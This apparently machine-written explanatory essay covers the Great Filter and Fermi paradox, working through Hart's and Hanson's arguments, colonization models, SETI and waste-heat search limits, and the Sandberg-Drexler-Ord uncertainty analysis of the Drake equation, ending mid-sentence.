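# Great Filter arguments: does the absence of advanced civilizations call for a single common explanation?

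## What are the failed civilizations, and has anyone observed one?

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given site in the universe goes from dead matter to a civilization that expands visibly through space. It may be one obstacle or many. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in *The Great Filter* (1998) to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any civilization but ours, even though the universe holds an enormous number of stars, many of them much older than the Sun. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in *Where Are They?* (2008) and asked what could stop almost every technological civilization if the obstacle still lies ahead of us.

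Nobody has observed a failed civilization. No one has found ruins on other planets, dead transmitters, or a world with the residue of a vanished industry. People infer the failures from the absence of observed civilizations and a premise about how many there ought to have been. Discussions of the filter can still read as if there were a record of repeated failures to explain, as there is after a run of plane crashes.

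### How the question arose

The discussion usually starts with a lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. His companions understood that he meant extraterrestrials, and laughed. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones (1985) collected letters from the three surviving companions. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi then making a chain of estimates (earthlike planets, life, humans, the duration of high technology) and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York recalled Fermi offering three possible explanations for their absence: interstellar flight is impossible, it is never worth the effort, or technological civilizations don't last long enough. York added that his memory of these last remarks was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them.

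That caveat matters for a later dispute over the name "Fermi paradox". Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. Gray relies on the remarks that York wanted discounted and leaves out the calculation that York recalled just before them. Gray is more convincing about authorship, since Fermi published nothing on the subject and the familiar form of the argument comes from the astronomer Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975).

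Hart began from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if others existed in our Galaxy, they would eventually have colonized it. At a tenth of the speed of light, with pauses between voyages, a colonizing frontier would cross the Galaxy in under two million years, and the Galaxy is about ten billion years old. Hart sorted the rival explanations into four groups (travel is infeasible, they choose not to come, they have not had time, they came and left) and rejected them all. His objection to the idea that they choose not to come has remained influential. A taste for spiritual contemplation might keep the inhabitants of one planet at home for a while, but to explain Fact A it would have to hold for every species in the Galaxy, at every stage of its history. He made the same objection to self-destruction, arguing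 that one or two civilizations might have perished in nuclear wars, but hardly every one of 10,000. Hart concluded that the 10,000 had never existed, which would mean that there are almost no failed civilizations because almost none arose in the first place.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists in Hart's argument with machines, and Brin (1983) gave the observation its lasting name in *The Great Silence*. The great silence is broader than Fact A because it covers the absence of signals and artifacts anywhere, as well as the absence of visitors. It therefore does not depend on whether anyone can travel between stars, a point that *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, stresses. In an essay first written in 1996 and revised in 1998, Hanson applied the silence to humanity's own prospects, arguing that the easier it was for life to reach our stage,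 the worse our chances are from here. Bostrom brought the argument to readers of *MIT Technology Review*, telling them he hoped Mars would prove sterile.

Successive retellings have claimed a broader absence on weaker evidence. It is about as certain as any fact that no aliens have settled on Earth, but much less certain that nobody is transmitting. The sky surveys that Gray cites, from around 2000, covered 0.3 GHz of the radio spectrum, and targeted searches of 800 stars covered 2 GHz, while the microwave window through Earth's atmosphere runs from 1 to 10 GHz. Radio searches are also a poor way to find extinct civilizations. If a civilization in our Galaxy stopped transmitting a million years ago, its last signals would have passed Earth long ago, leaving nothing for a receiver to detect.

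### From a star system to an explosion

Hanson laid out a best-guess route from dead matter to visible expansion, with the warning that the list is incomplete:

1. The right star system, including organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life, without a cell nucleus
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
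8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson uses "explosion" to mean expansion outward at close to the speed of light, filling nearly every niche that holds usable matter or energy, until the settled region is too large for any single disaster to end it. He infers from the silence that at least one of the steps is far less probable than it looks. The inference does not by itself identify which step, because a planet that stalled at step two and one that stalled at step seven look equally lifeless from a great distance.

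At stage nine, machine intelligence is the expected means of travel. In a passage that Gray quotes, Tipler proposed a self-replicating constructor with roughly human-level intelligence, which could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years using the rockets of his day. Ornstein (1982) wrote in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a letter on Tipler's argument, that machines avoid both the cost of keeping humanoids alive and their fragility. Hanson also expected self-reproducing machine minds, either artificial or uploaded from biological brains, that would weigh less than a kilogram and be possible within a few centuries.

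Bostrom describes a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the concept of a universal constructor), as a spacecraft controlled by artificial intelligence. It lands on a planet, moon or asteroid, mines material to build several copies of itself, and launches them toward other stars, where each copy does the same. At a tenth of light speed, the probes would spread across the Galaxy in a couple of million years. At a hundredth, it might take twenty million, which is still very short compared with the billions of years intelligent life takes to evolve. Because a civilization has to build and launch only the first few probes, a single one anywhere in the Galaxy could fill it with them.

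Interstellar travel does not strictly require machine intelligence. Hart proposed ships on which several generations would live and die, with each ship setting out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. A civilization could in principle spread slowly without thinking machines, and one that built them might never leave home. So if someone infers from the silence that nearly every site fails before producing spacefaring machine intelligence, the silence is evidence only about spacefaring, and the part about machine intelligence rests on an assumption about how civilizations would travel.

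### What counts as a failure

The word "failure" covers outcomes that have little in common. A site may never produce advanced machine intelligence. This includes a civilization that destroys itself with nuclear weapons first, but also a lifeless pond in which no molecule ever began to copy itself, which nobody would call a failed civilization. Or a site may produce machine intelligence and then lose everything, including the machines. Or its civilization may build such machines and survive for a billion years, perhaps doing very well, without ever spreading in a way that we could see. Hanson allows for this last case. If fast travel between stars is effectively impossible even for machine minds, he argues, a civilization like ours has a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving its solar system. The reasons that York attributed to Fermi already mixed these cases, since two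 describe civilizations that stay at home and one describes civilizations that die.

Some notation helps keep them apart. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström 2015) uses three quantities: *N*, the number of sites where life could begin; *p*, the chance that such a site reaches humanity's present stage; and *q*, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand visibly. If *N* were a million, *p* one in a thousand and *q* one in a hundred, we should expect about a thousand sites to reach our stage and about ten of those to expand. We can add *K*, the number of civilizations that actually have reached our stage. In this example, *K* would be near a thousand. In the real universe it is at least one, because we are here, and it may be exactly one.

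*p* measures the early filter, the part before humanity's present stage. An extremely improbable origin of life would belong to it. *q* measures the late filter, which would include a weapon that ends nearly every technological species. A small *q* does not have to mean extinction, because it also covers civilizations that survive without expanding. Verendel and Häggström make a small mistake here when they give the discovery of an extinct human-level civilization a probability of *p*(1 − *q*), which treats every civilization that does not expand as extinct. Still, their model allows for an observation that would show a late failure directly, though nobody has made one so far.

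One more term is needed before the numbers can do any work. The fates of two sites are *independent* when, with *p* and *q* held fixed, learning what happened at one does not change the chances at the other, as with two coins tossed in separate rooms. Now take a million independent sites and compare two worlds. In the first, *p* is one in a million and *q* is one half. About one civilization reaches our stage, and it has an even chance of expanding. In the second, *p* is one half and *q* is one in a million. Half a million civilizations reach our stage, and all of them, or all but one or two, come to nothing that anyone can see. The chance that a site makes it all the way is *pq*, which is the same in both worlds, so the chance that no site does is also the same:

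$$(1-pq)^N \approx 0.61$$

Half a million civilizations fail in one scenario and at most one fails in the other, but the absence of advanced civilizations is equally likely in both.

What an observer should believe about the two worlds then depends on something other than the empty sky. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account; a person who draws one coin from a bag that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin should start with a prior of one half for each. Bayes' rule states how evidence *E* changes the odds between two hypotheses:

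$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

If the coin from the bag lands heads three times in a row, the odds that it is two-headed rise from even to eight to one, because a two-headed coin would always do this and a fair coin would do it one time in eight. When both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the last fraction equals one and the odds don't change.

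Several different outcomes are called failure. One view is that civilizations hardly ever build advanced machine intelligence, another is that they build it and perish, and a third is that they build it and stay home out of sight. If all three views make visible expansion equally rare, they predict the absence of visible civilizations equally well, so that absence alone gives no reason to favor one over the others. Evidence from biology or from the study of dangerous technologies could distinguish them, and there is a dispute about whether our own existence also counts as evidence.

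### What a common explanation could mean

Even if *K* is large and the failures are real, the demand for a single explanation of them can mean several things, and the case for it depends on which one is meant.

A common explanation can mean a single physical event or agent that stops many civilizations. The standard example is the "deadly probes" described in *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's paper. In this scenario, one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out self-replicating machines that destroy any other civilization shortly after it discovers radio. The victims' fates are not independent, because the same machines visit all of them. This kind of explanation is simple, since one unusual species accounts for any number of failures, but it needs an agent that reaches everywhere and stays out of sight. Hanson doubts that the probes would stay out of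 sight because, if colonizing were easy, they would benefit from settling the systems they visited. Settling would produce more probes and deny resources to rivals, so we should see the settlements.

A common explanation can also mean a recurring cause, the same kind of thing arising separately in each civilization. Bostrom, for example, supposes a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always leads to disaster for them. Because the civilizations don't affect one another, their fates can be strictly independent even if they all die from the same kind of cause. Hart's old objection applies here, since the cause would have to work reliably on species with different bodies, societies and histories. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, makes the related complaint that stories in which all civilizations hide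 or annihilate themselves rely on strong claims about universal alien motives or social dynamics, when we have no comparable knowledge of our own world.

The failures may instead have mixed causes and share only a low rate of success. Of a thousand civilizations, 400 might die in wars and 350 of engineered diseases, while the other 250 never leave home. No single cause accounts for most of the losses, yet none of the civilizations expand, the same result as if one weapon had killed them all. According to the lecturer's summary, Brin's paper assumes that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity, which makes mixed causes the natural default. On that assumption, anyone who proposes a shared event or a recurring cause has to identify the mechanism, and anyone who proposes mixed causes has to explain why so many different histories all end without a single success.

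Ours is the only civilization known to have reached our stage, and it has not failed yet. If no others have reached it (*K* = 1), there are no failures to explain, whether by a common cause or by separate ones.

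## How does the argument get from an empty sky to a filter?

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The universe contains a very large number, *N*, of sites where life could begin.
2. At least some civilizations that survive past our stage would expand through space.
3. Expansion is fast compared with the age of the universe.
4. We would notice an expansion that had reached us or taken over the stars we can see.
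5. We notice none.
6. Therefore *pq*, the chance that a given site ends up producing a visible expansion, is extremely small.

For the number of sites we can start with Bostrom's count of stars in the observable universe: about 100 billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, or 10²². With that many independent sites, the formula for the chance that none of them produces a visible expansion simplifies:

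$$(1-pq)^N \approx e^{-Npq}$$

where *Npq* is the number of expansions we should expect. If *pq* is 10⁻²², we should expect one, and the chance of getting none is 0.37, which is nothing remarkable. If *pq* is 10⁻²⁰, we should expect a hundred, and the chance of getting none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A hundredfold change in *pq* takes the empty sky from ordinary to practically impossible.

Astronomers who look for signals and find none use the same arithmetic, which they call the "rule of three". If *n* independent tries produce no success, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. With 10²² sites, *pq* is below about 3 × 10⁻²². Hanson got roughly 10⁻²² in the appendix to his essay.

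This bounds only the product *pq*. It doesn't determine how the filter divides between *p* and *q*, or whether the filter has one cause or many. The calculation also treats *pq* as a single fixed number, but someone who is unsure by many orders of magnitude how often life begins might already have expected an empty sky.

The bound on *q* depends on the visibility premise, but not on the premise that some civilizations would expand. Civilizations that survive but stay at home also keep *q* low, so the bound holds even if none ever wants to leave. The expansion premise is needed to interpret a tiny *q* as a threat. If most survivors would expand, a tiny *q* means that there are hardly any survivors, but if hardly any would expand, a tiny *q* is harmless.

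### Would anyone expand?

Hanson's case for expansion rests on natural selection and assumes little about what civilizations want. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could, and it takes only a few members of one species to try a new one. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples in Europe explored instead. Hanson expects the same of our descendants even if most of them prefer to turn inward, because the few who leave will end up with more descendants. Even people who lived entirely in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run their computers, and would spread out in case of a local disaster.

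He adds that a population growing at historical rates, which he puts above 0.001% a year, would outgrow the computing capacity of the whole observable universe well within a million years. This is wrong at 0.001%, which would multiply a population by only about 22,000 in a million years, but it holds at 0.1%, where the multiplier has more than 400 digits.

Hanson acknowledges that selection needs variation. A civilization could escape selection if a world government controlled reproduction, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas, and also prevented selection through politics. He finds it hard to believe that nearly every civilization would do this, though it is easier to believe that one would.

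Bostrom gives five reasons to expect that some advanced civilization would expand into space. Life on Earth spreads to every place that can sustain it. Humans have spread over the whole planet and keep a space station in orbit at vast expense. Most of the available matter and energy is in space. A civilization that stayed at home might decide to expand after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter. Even if it never did, it would be enough for some other civilization to set out.

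The argument relies mostly on that last reason, which depends on *K*, the number of civilizations that have reached our stage. It would be very surprising if a million civilizations all stayed at home, but not much of a coincidence if three did. Reluctance can therefore explain the rest of the absence only if civilizations are rare.

Much of the long dispute about motives depends on this question of numbers. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that self-replicating probes would be too dangerous for anyone to build. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) recounts their further suggestion that some civilizations might build probes that prey on other probes. Duncan Forgan later modelled such predators and found that they would not usually reduce the probe population by much. Prudence faces Hart's objection that it would have to prevail everywhere. *Observational Constraints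 on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) extends that requirement to every obstacle to settling the Galaxy, whether technical, economic, political or moral.

The energy needed for interstellar travel is a better candidate than prudence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Stephen Ashworth that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light would take 6,900 zettajoules, about six years' output of an economy of 900 billion people spread across a solar system. That might well deter everyone from sending people, but the machines that Hanson has in mind weigh less than a kilogram.

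### How far could an expansion have got by now?

Bostrom's estimate that crossing the Galaxy would take two to twenty million years assumes ships that nobody has built. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modeled settlement with much slower ships. In their model, each settled system sends probes of limited range to nearby systems, only some of which are fit to settle, and the stars also move.

The stars' movement matters a great deal. Stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres a second, so a settlement with no target in range only has to wait for one to come by. In earlier models with fixed stars, expansion could stall at that point. With moving stars, even in the slowest case, the settlement front crosses the Galaxy in about 300 million years, some 3% of the Galaxy's age. Filling in the systems behind the front, from one settled system to 100 billion, takes about 36 doublings. The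 Galaxy is old enough for all of them unless settlements launch less than once every 270 million years.

If crossing a galaxy is that easy, there is little reason to consider only civilizations from our own. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why no expansion has arrived from another one. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied the energy needed to spread between galaxies. Kipping has now used a deliberately simple model with three inputs to calculate how much of the universe such expansions would have filled.

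Each galaxy has a small constant chance λ per unit of time of starting an expansion. From then on a sphere grows around it at speed *u*, and every galaxy that the sphere sweeps over counts as filled. In a universe of fixed size with *n* galaxies per unit of volume, the expected number of expansions to have reached a given galaxy after a time *T* would be

$$X=\lambda T+\frac{\pi}{3}\,n\,\lambda\,u^{3}\,T^{4}$$

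and the chance that the galaxy is still untouched would be *e*⁻ˣ (with *X* as the exponent). The first term covers an expansion that starts in the galaxy itself. The second covers arrivals from elsewhere. It grows with the fourth power of time because the spheres grow in three dimensions while new ones keep starting. Kipping's main calculation also includes the expansion of the universe, which holds slow travellers back.

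Suppose no expansion could start until 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which gives other planets about as long as Earth took to produce us. At a tenth of light speed, half of all galaxies would be filled by today if only one galaxy in a million had ever started an expansion. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Under the more cautious assumption that nothing starts before 7.3 billion years, the figure for a tenth of light speed rises to one in 240,000. In each case, ten times as many starts would increase the filled share from 50% to 99.9%.

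Kipping's numbers strengthen the argument by bringing in other galaxies, but they also correct it. One galaxy in a billion is about one star in 10²⁰, a hundred times more frequent than the 10⁻²² that comes from counting every star in the observable universe. Most of those stars should not be counted, because their light left before a planet like Earth could have produced anyone, and we could not have seen or been reached by anything that has happened there since. A fairer bound on *pq*, assuming travel near light speed, is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The correction is small compared with the size of the filter. Our untouched surroundings may also be weaker evidence than they look, because nobody could arise in a region that others had already taken over.

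### Settled galaxies with empty patches

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues are better known for a contrary result, that a galaxy can be full of civilizations while Earth goes unvisited for a long time.

They get there by letting settlements die. Let *T*ₛ be the average lifetime of a settlement and *T*ₗ the average time it needs to launch a probe at a suitable system. In the long run the fraction of suitable systems that are occupied settles at

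$$X=1-\frac{T_l}{T_s}$$

If settlements last ten times as long as they need for a launch, 90% of suitable systems are occupied. If they last twice as long, half are. If they don't last long enough for one launch, settlement dies out. Good worlds may also be scarce, which the paper calls the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel about a planet that seems habitable but proves impossible to live on. With 3% of systems suitable and settlements lasting a million years, the chance that Earth has gone unvisited for the past million years is about 10%. In one simulation, the settlements survived in tight clusters that kept resettling one another, with wide empty regions between them, and a randomly chosen system had about an 89% chance of going unvisited for that long.

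These results break Hart's inference from an unsettled Earth to an empty Galaxy, but only under rather special conditions. When good worlds are scarce, each settlement has to found about one successor on average over its lifetime. Settlements die out if the average is lower and fill the Galaxy if it is much higher. The million-year horizon is also short. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose it because their simulations ran no longer, and they argue that older visits might have left no trace we could find, since a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly be missing from the geological record. If visits are uncorrelated, however, a 10% chance of being left alone for one million years becomes a one-in-ten-billion chance for ten million years. The clustered case may hold up better, because the empty regions can last.

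Settlement by machines would weaken the result further. Kipping points out that the scarcity of pleasant worlds matters for biological settlers but much less for probes that need only raw material. Nearly every system would suit a probe that can use asteroids.

Even if the galaxy is settled only in patches, the visibility premise still applies, because many systems would be inhabited. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that if all the settlers have avoided the Solar System, the Milky Way should be full of stars with potentially detectable technology. And if settlers missed us only because settlement of the Milky Way was inefficient, we have no reason to expect the same of every other galaxy.

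### Civilizations that hide or leave us alone

The astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973 that extraterrestrials know about us and keep away, as visitors to a nature reserve might. This idea is usually called the zoo hypothesis. Bostrom says he can't conclusively rule it out, but he sets it aside as implausible.

Hanson accepts that some places would be left wild, but he objects to the scale a reserve would need to explain what we see. Our Galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so if we live in a reserve, it includes all the matter we can see. The owners would learn less from each additional wild galaxy, while anyone who used the matter instead would gain an advantage over those who didn't. Someone would also have to stop others from taking that matter. Hanson notes that the energy of a single star could power an intermittent signal that a civilization like ours could detect from across the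 universe, so one dissenter anywhere could reveal the reserve to us.

Preventing that takes coordination, and the speed of light makes coordination slow. An order sent across our Galaxy takes 100,000 years to arrive, and between galaxies it takes millions. Hanson's social explanation works if travel faster than light is possible and the first civilization to expand has a strong central government and a peculiar taste for untouched nature. It could then impose that taste on everyone who came later. Without such travel, a strong majority of civilizations would have to develop the same taste independently and be able to defend their reserves against neighbours who had put every star to use. Hanson offers this as the best purely social explanation he can construct, and to illustrate how extreme its assumptions must be.

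His reply works against a universal zoo but is much weaker against a local one. A few neighbours could agree to leave one inhabited planet alone without any galactic government. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think it is just as plausible that very old civilizations would leave native life undisturbed as that they would conquer it. But neighbours who spare Earth while using other stars should be visible at those stars. The hypothesis therefore also requires them to be discreet, unless their activity would be hard for us to see anyway. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that this is true of industry run by artificial intelligence.

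### What would the searches have found?

*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) estimates how much of the range of possible radio signals has been covered by the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It describes signals by eight properties, including the transmitter's position, its frequency and how often it repeats. It considers distances up to about 33,000 light-years, frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and an effective power of at least 10¹³ watts, roughly that of the planetary radar at Arecibo. (Effective power is what a transmitter would need to produce an equally strong signal if it radiated equally in all directions; a dish that focuses its beam needs far less.) The large searches included in the estimate had together covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. The same fraction of Earth's oceans would be about 8,000 litres, enough to fill a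 large hot tub.

Recent work has added little to the fraction searched. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that its full campaign with the Allen Telescope Array in California would cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the same kind of search space. That is at most about half a percent of what Wright and colleagues had already counted.

The hot tub comparison describes how much of the search space we have covered, which is different from the chance that we would have noticed something. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the method gives every part of the space equal weight, although much of it may have almost no chance of containing a signal. The volume also grows with the fifth power of distance, so half of it lies in the outermost 13% of the range. A search could therefore cover every nearby star thoroughly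 and still cover almost none of the total volume.

Limits on the share of stars with transmitters are easier to interpret. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, concludes that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has an always-on transmitter that his group's searches could have detected. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) estimates by simulation that about 301,000 stars happened to lie in the background of 1,229 telescope pointings. The absence of signals implies that fewer than one star in 100,000 has a continuous transmitter above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) describes a less sensitive search. At the median distance, it could have detected only transmitters above about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, some eighty times the power that astronomers associate with a civilization using the resources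 of a whole planet.

These results are informative, but they still allow for many civilizations. If Margot's limit held across the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, it would permit six million transmitters. The limit also covers only transmitters that are on continuously, so it doesn't constrain the number of civilizations that signal for a week every century or never signal.

Waste heat is harder to hide than radio signals. A civilization that runs on starlight must shed the energy it uses, mostly as infrared radiation. Freeman Dyson pointed this out in 1960, and a swarm of collectors around a star is now called a Dyson sphere. If a civilization surrounded a large share of the stars in a galaxy, the whole galaxy would look dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in the infrared. Astronomers can therefore search for civilizations that aren't signalling, and one observation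 of a galaxy covers 100 billion stars.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), by Griffith and colleagues, describes the best-known search of this kind. The search covered about 100,000 galaxies, and none had a civilization using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. Wright and colleagues consider this a weak limit because 85% is close to the most that any civilization could use. The result does not rule out a civilization that uses a third of its galaxy's light.

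Two searches from 2026 test for lower levels of waste heat, but each has limitations. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, examined 19,617 galaxies. They conclude that at most one in about 6,200 converts starlight equal to at least 21% of the Milky Way's output into heat at around room temperature. Their method attributes all the measured infrared light to technology, so it can set upper limits but cannot identify a civilization. It also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of dusty starbursts or active black holes, and a galactic civilization might have those colours.

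Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy together, using 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. To test the method, they added artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 test cases. In quiet galaxies, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5% of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies showed a swarm, but with a sample that small, as many as 2.6% of galaxies could have swarms that capture a quarter of the light. They plan to extend this sensitive search to about ten million galaxies.

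### Missing signals or missing settlers?

Applying the rule of three to each absence shows how much it contributes. The limits below are order-of-magnitude figures that assume 100 billion stars per galaxy. The last two use Kipping's model with the earlier starting date.

| What is missing | What an expanding civilization would have to do | 95% upper limit on *pq* |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers on Earth from our own Galaxy | Settle nearly every system, including ours | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
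| Galaxies, among 100,000, with most of their starlight in use | Capture nearly all the light of its own galaxy | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Settlers from any galaxy, at a tenth of light speed | Spread between galaxies and settle ours | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Settlers from any galaxy, near light speed | The same, much faster | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The table leaves out radio searches because they put an upper limit on a different quantity, the number of transmitters operating now. The Galaxy could contain a million of those even if no civilization had ever expanded. The argument for a very large filter rests almost entirely on the absence of settlers. The absence of signals adds little, so the argument would be only slightly weaker if our radio searches turned out to have been poor.

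We therefore need to be exact about which settlers we know to be missing. Hanson claims that we would know if advanced life had colonized Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart. He is surely right, but he allows that smaller colonies in the belt could be hard to detect. Wright and colleagues point out that humans can cross the planet in days, but most spots on Earth show no obvious sign of us. If "settled" means only that a machine has been here, nobody knows whether the Solar System has been settled. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) finds that the scientific literature has given relatively little consideration to alien artifacts in the Solar System, and *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes probes as arguably much harder to discover than transmissions.

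The tiny values of *pq* therefore apply to civilizations that spread everywhere and rebuild what they find. Most people would call a civilization successful if it had left one small, inert probe among the asteroids of every star in the Galaxy, yet we would have no evidence against its existence.

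## Was an empty sky surprising in the first place?

The case for a very large filter depends on the silence being surprising. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it seems surprising only because people multiply a single best guess for each unknown without accounting for how uncertain those guesses are. If they are right, the silence can be explained without anything special that stops civilizations, let alone one thing that stops nearly all of them.

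### The Drake equation

The guesses usually go into an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to organize a meeting about searching for signals. It estimates how many civilizations in our Galaxy are detectable at any one time. Most authors write that number as *N*, but *C* avoids confusion with the number of sites:

$$C=(R_*\,f_p\,n_e)\,(f_l\,f_i)\,(f_c\,L)$$

| Factor | Meaning | Range that Sandberg and colleagues use |
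|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| $n_e$ | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | Practically 0 to 1 |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
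| $L$ | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Kipping and Lewis (2024) point out in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that the factors before *L* in the Drake equation multiply to give the rate at which detectable civilizations appear. If one appeared every ten years and each lasted a thousand years, a hundred would exist at any time. The factors up to intelligence roughly correspond to the early filter, and the last two to the late one. The equation has no factor for travel between stars.

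### Why best guesses mislead

Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy example of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, where a civilization arises around a star only if nine steps all succeed. All we know about each step is that its chance of success lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion per star, so we should expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

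To keep the uncertainty, we can draw each of the nine chances at random from its range, multiply them, and calculate how likely an empty galaxy would be. Over many repetitions, the probability of an empty galaxy averages 21%.

The mean number of civilizations is still 100, but a minority of draws with very large numbers, up to about 51,000, raise it well above the median of about nine. It doesn't take much bad luck to get far fewer. If all nine chances were 0.05 rather than 0.1, the expected number would be only 0.2.

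The error always goes in the same direction. With *E* for the average over our uncertainty,

$$P(\text{empty})=E\left[e^{-C}\right]\;\geq\; e^{-E[C]}$$

because the curve *e*⁻ˣ bends upward. Someone who puts the mean into the formula will always make an empty sky look less likely than it should, or at best equally likely. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates this with a coin: God makes ten billion civilizations if it lands heads and none but ours if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but anyone who sees none should just conclude that the coin landed tails.

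The random draws represent what we don't know about one universe. They don't require a population of universes with different chemistry.

### What the full analysis found

Sandberg and colleagues ran the Drake equation in two ways. In the first, they combined published estimates of each factor at random. This gave a 30% chance that the expected number of civilizations per galaxy is below one, even though they thought the published estimates leaned optimistic because skeptics seldom publish theirs. But Tipler (1980) inferred one of the lowest estimates from the absence of alien probes, so that estimate can't be used to work out what we should have expected before looking.

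The second analysis used the ranges in the table. For every factor except the origin of life, it treated each power of ten within the range as equally likely. It gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, and the median was 0.32.

For the origin of life they used a rate:

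$$f_l=1-e^{-\lambda Vt}$$

Here *λ* is how often life begins per unit of volume and time in a suitable environment, *V* is the volume available on a planet, and *t* is the time available. The product *λVt* is the expected number of origins of life on one planet. Their central estimate is around one, but the spread is enormous. They give about half of the probability to cases where life is nearly universal, and much of the rest to cases where it is extremely rare.

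Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran this model and got 48% and 26%. The difference seems to come from the units. Their figures are consistent with a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 powers of ten, while the original figures are consistent with 50 powers of ten. Even with less than half the spread, the model gives about a one-in-four chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

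*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its model, planets move up and down between four stages, from no life to a space age, and we detect a civilization only if it is close enough and its signals arrived during the 65 years in which we could have noticed them. Across a wide range of settings, the median chance of contact by now is below 42%. It is below 6% if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, as Earth did. This is a good reason not to worry about the lack of signals, but it doesn't explain the absence of settlers, which is the stronger part of the evidence.

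### Where the blame falls

Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52%. How much the silence raises that chance depends on what they take us to have observed. If we have only checked about a thousand stars and found nothing, the chance rises to 53%. If no civilization has rebuilt a nearby galaxy, it rises to 66%, assuming that about half of civilizations would want to and 1% of those would succeed. If any civilization in the Galaxy would probably have settled it by now, the chance rises to 99.6%.

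They then ask which factors must be lower. The median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of about 2 at most. They conclude that the silence is good news for us, or at least not much of a threat.

We can see why with just two factors. Let *x* and *y* be their logarithms, independent and with bell-shaped uncertainty of widths *σₓ* and *σᵧ*. If the product turns out to be *d* powers of ten lower than we expected, our best estimate of *x* should fall by

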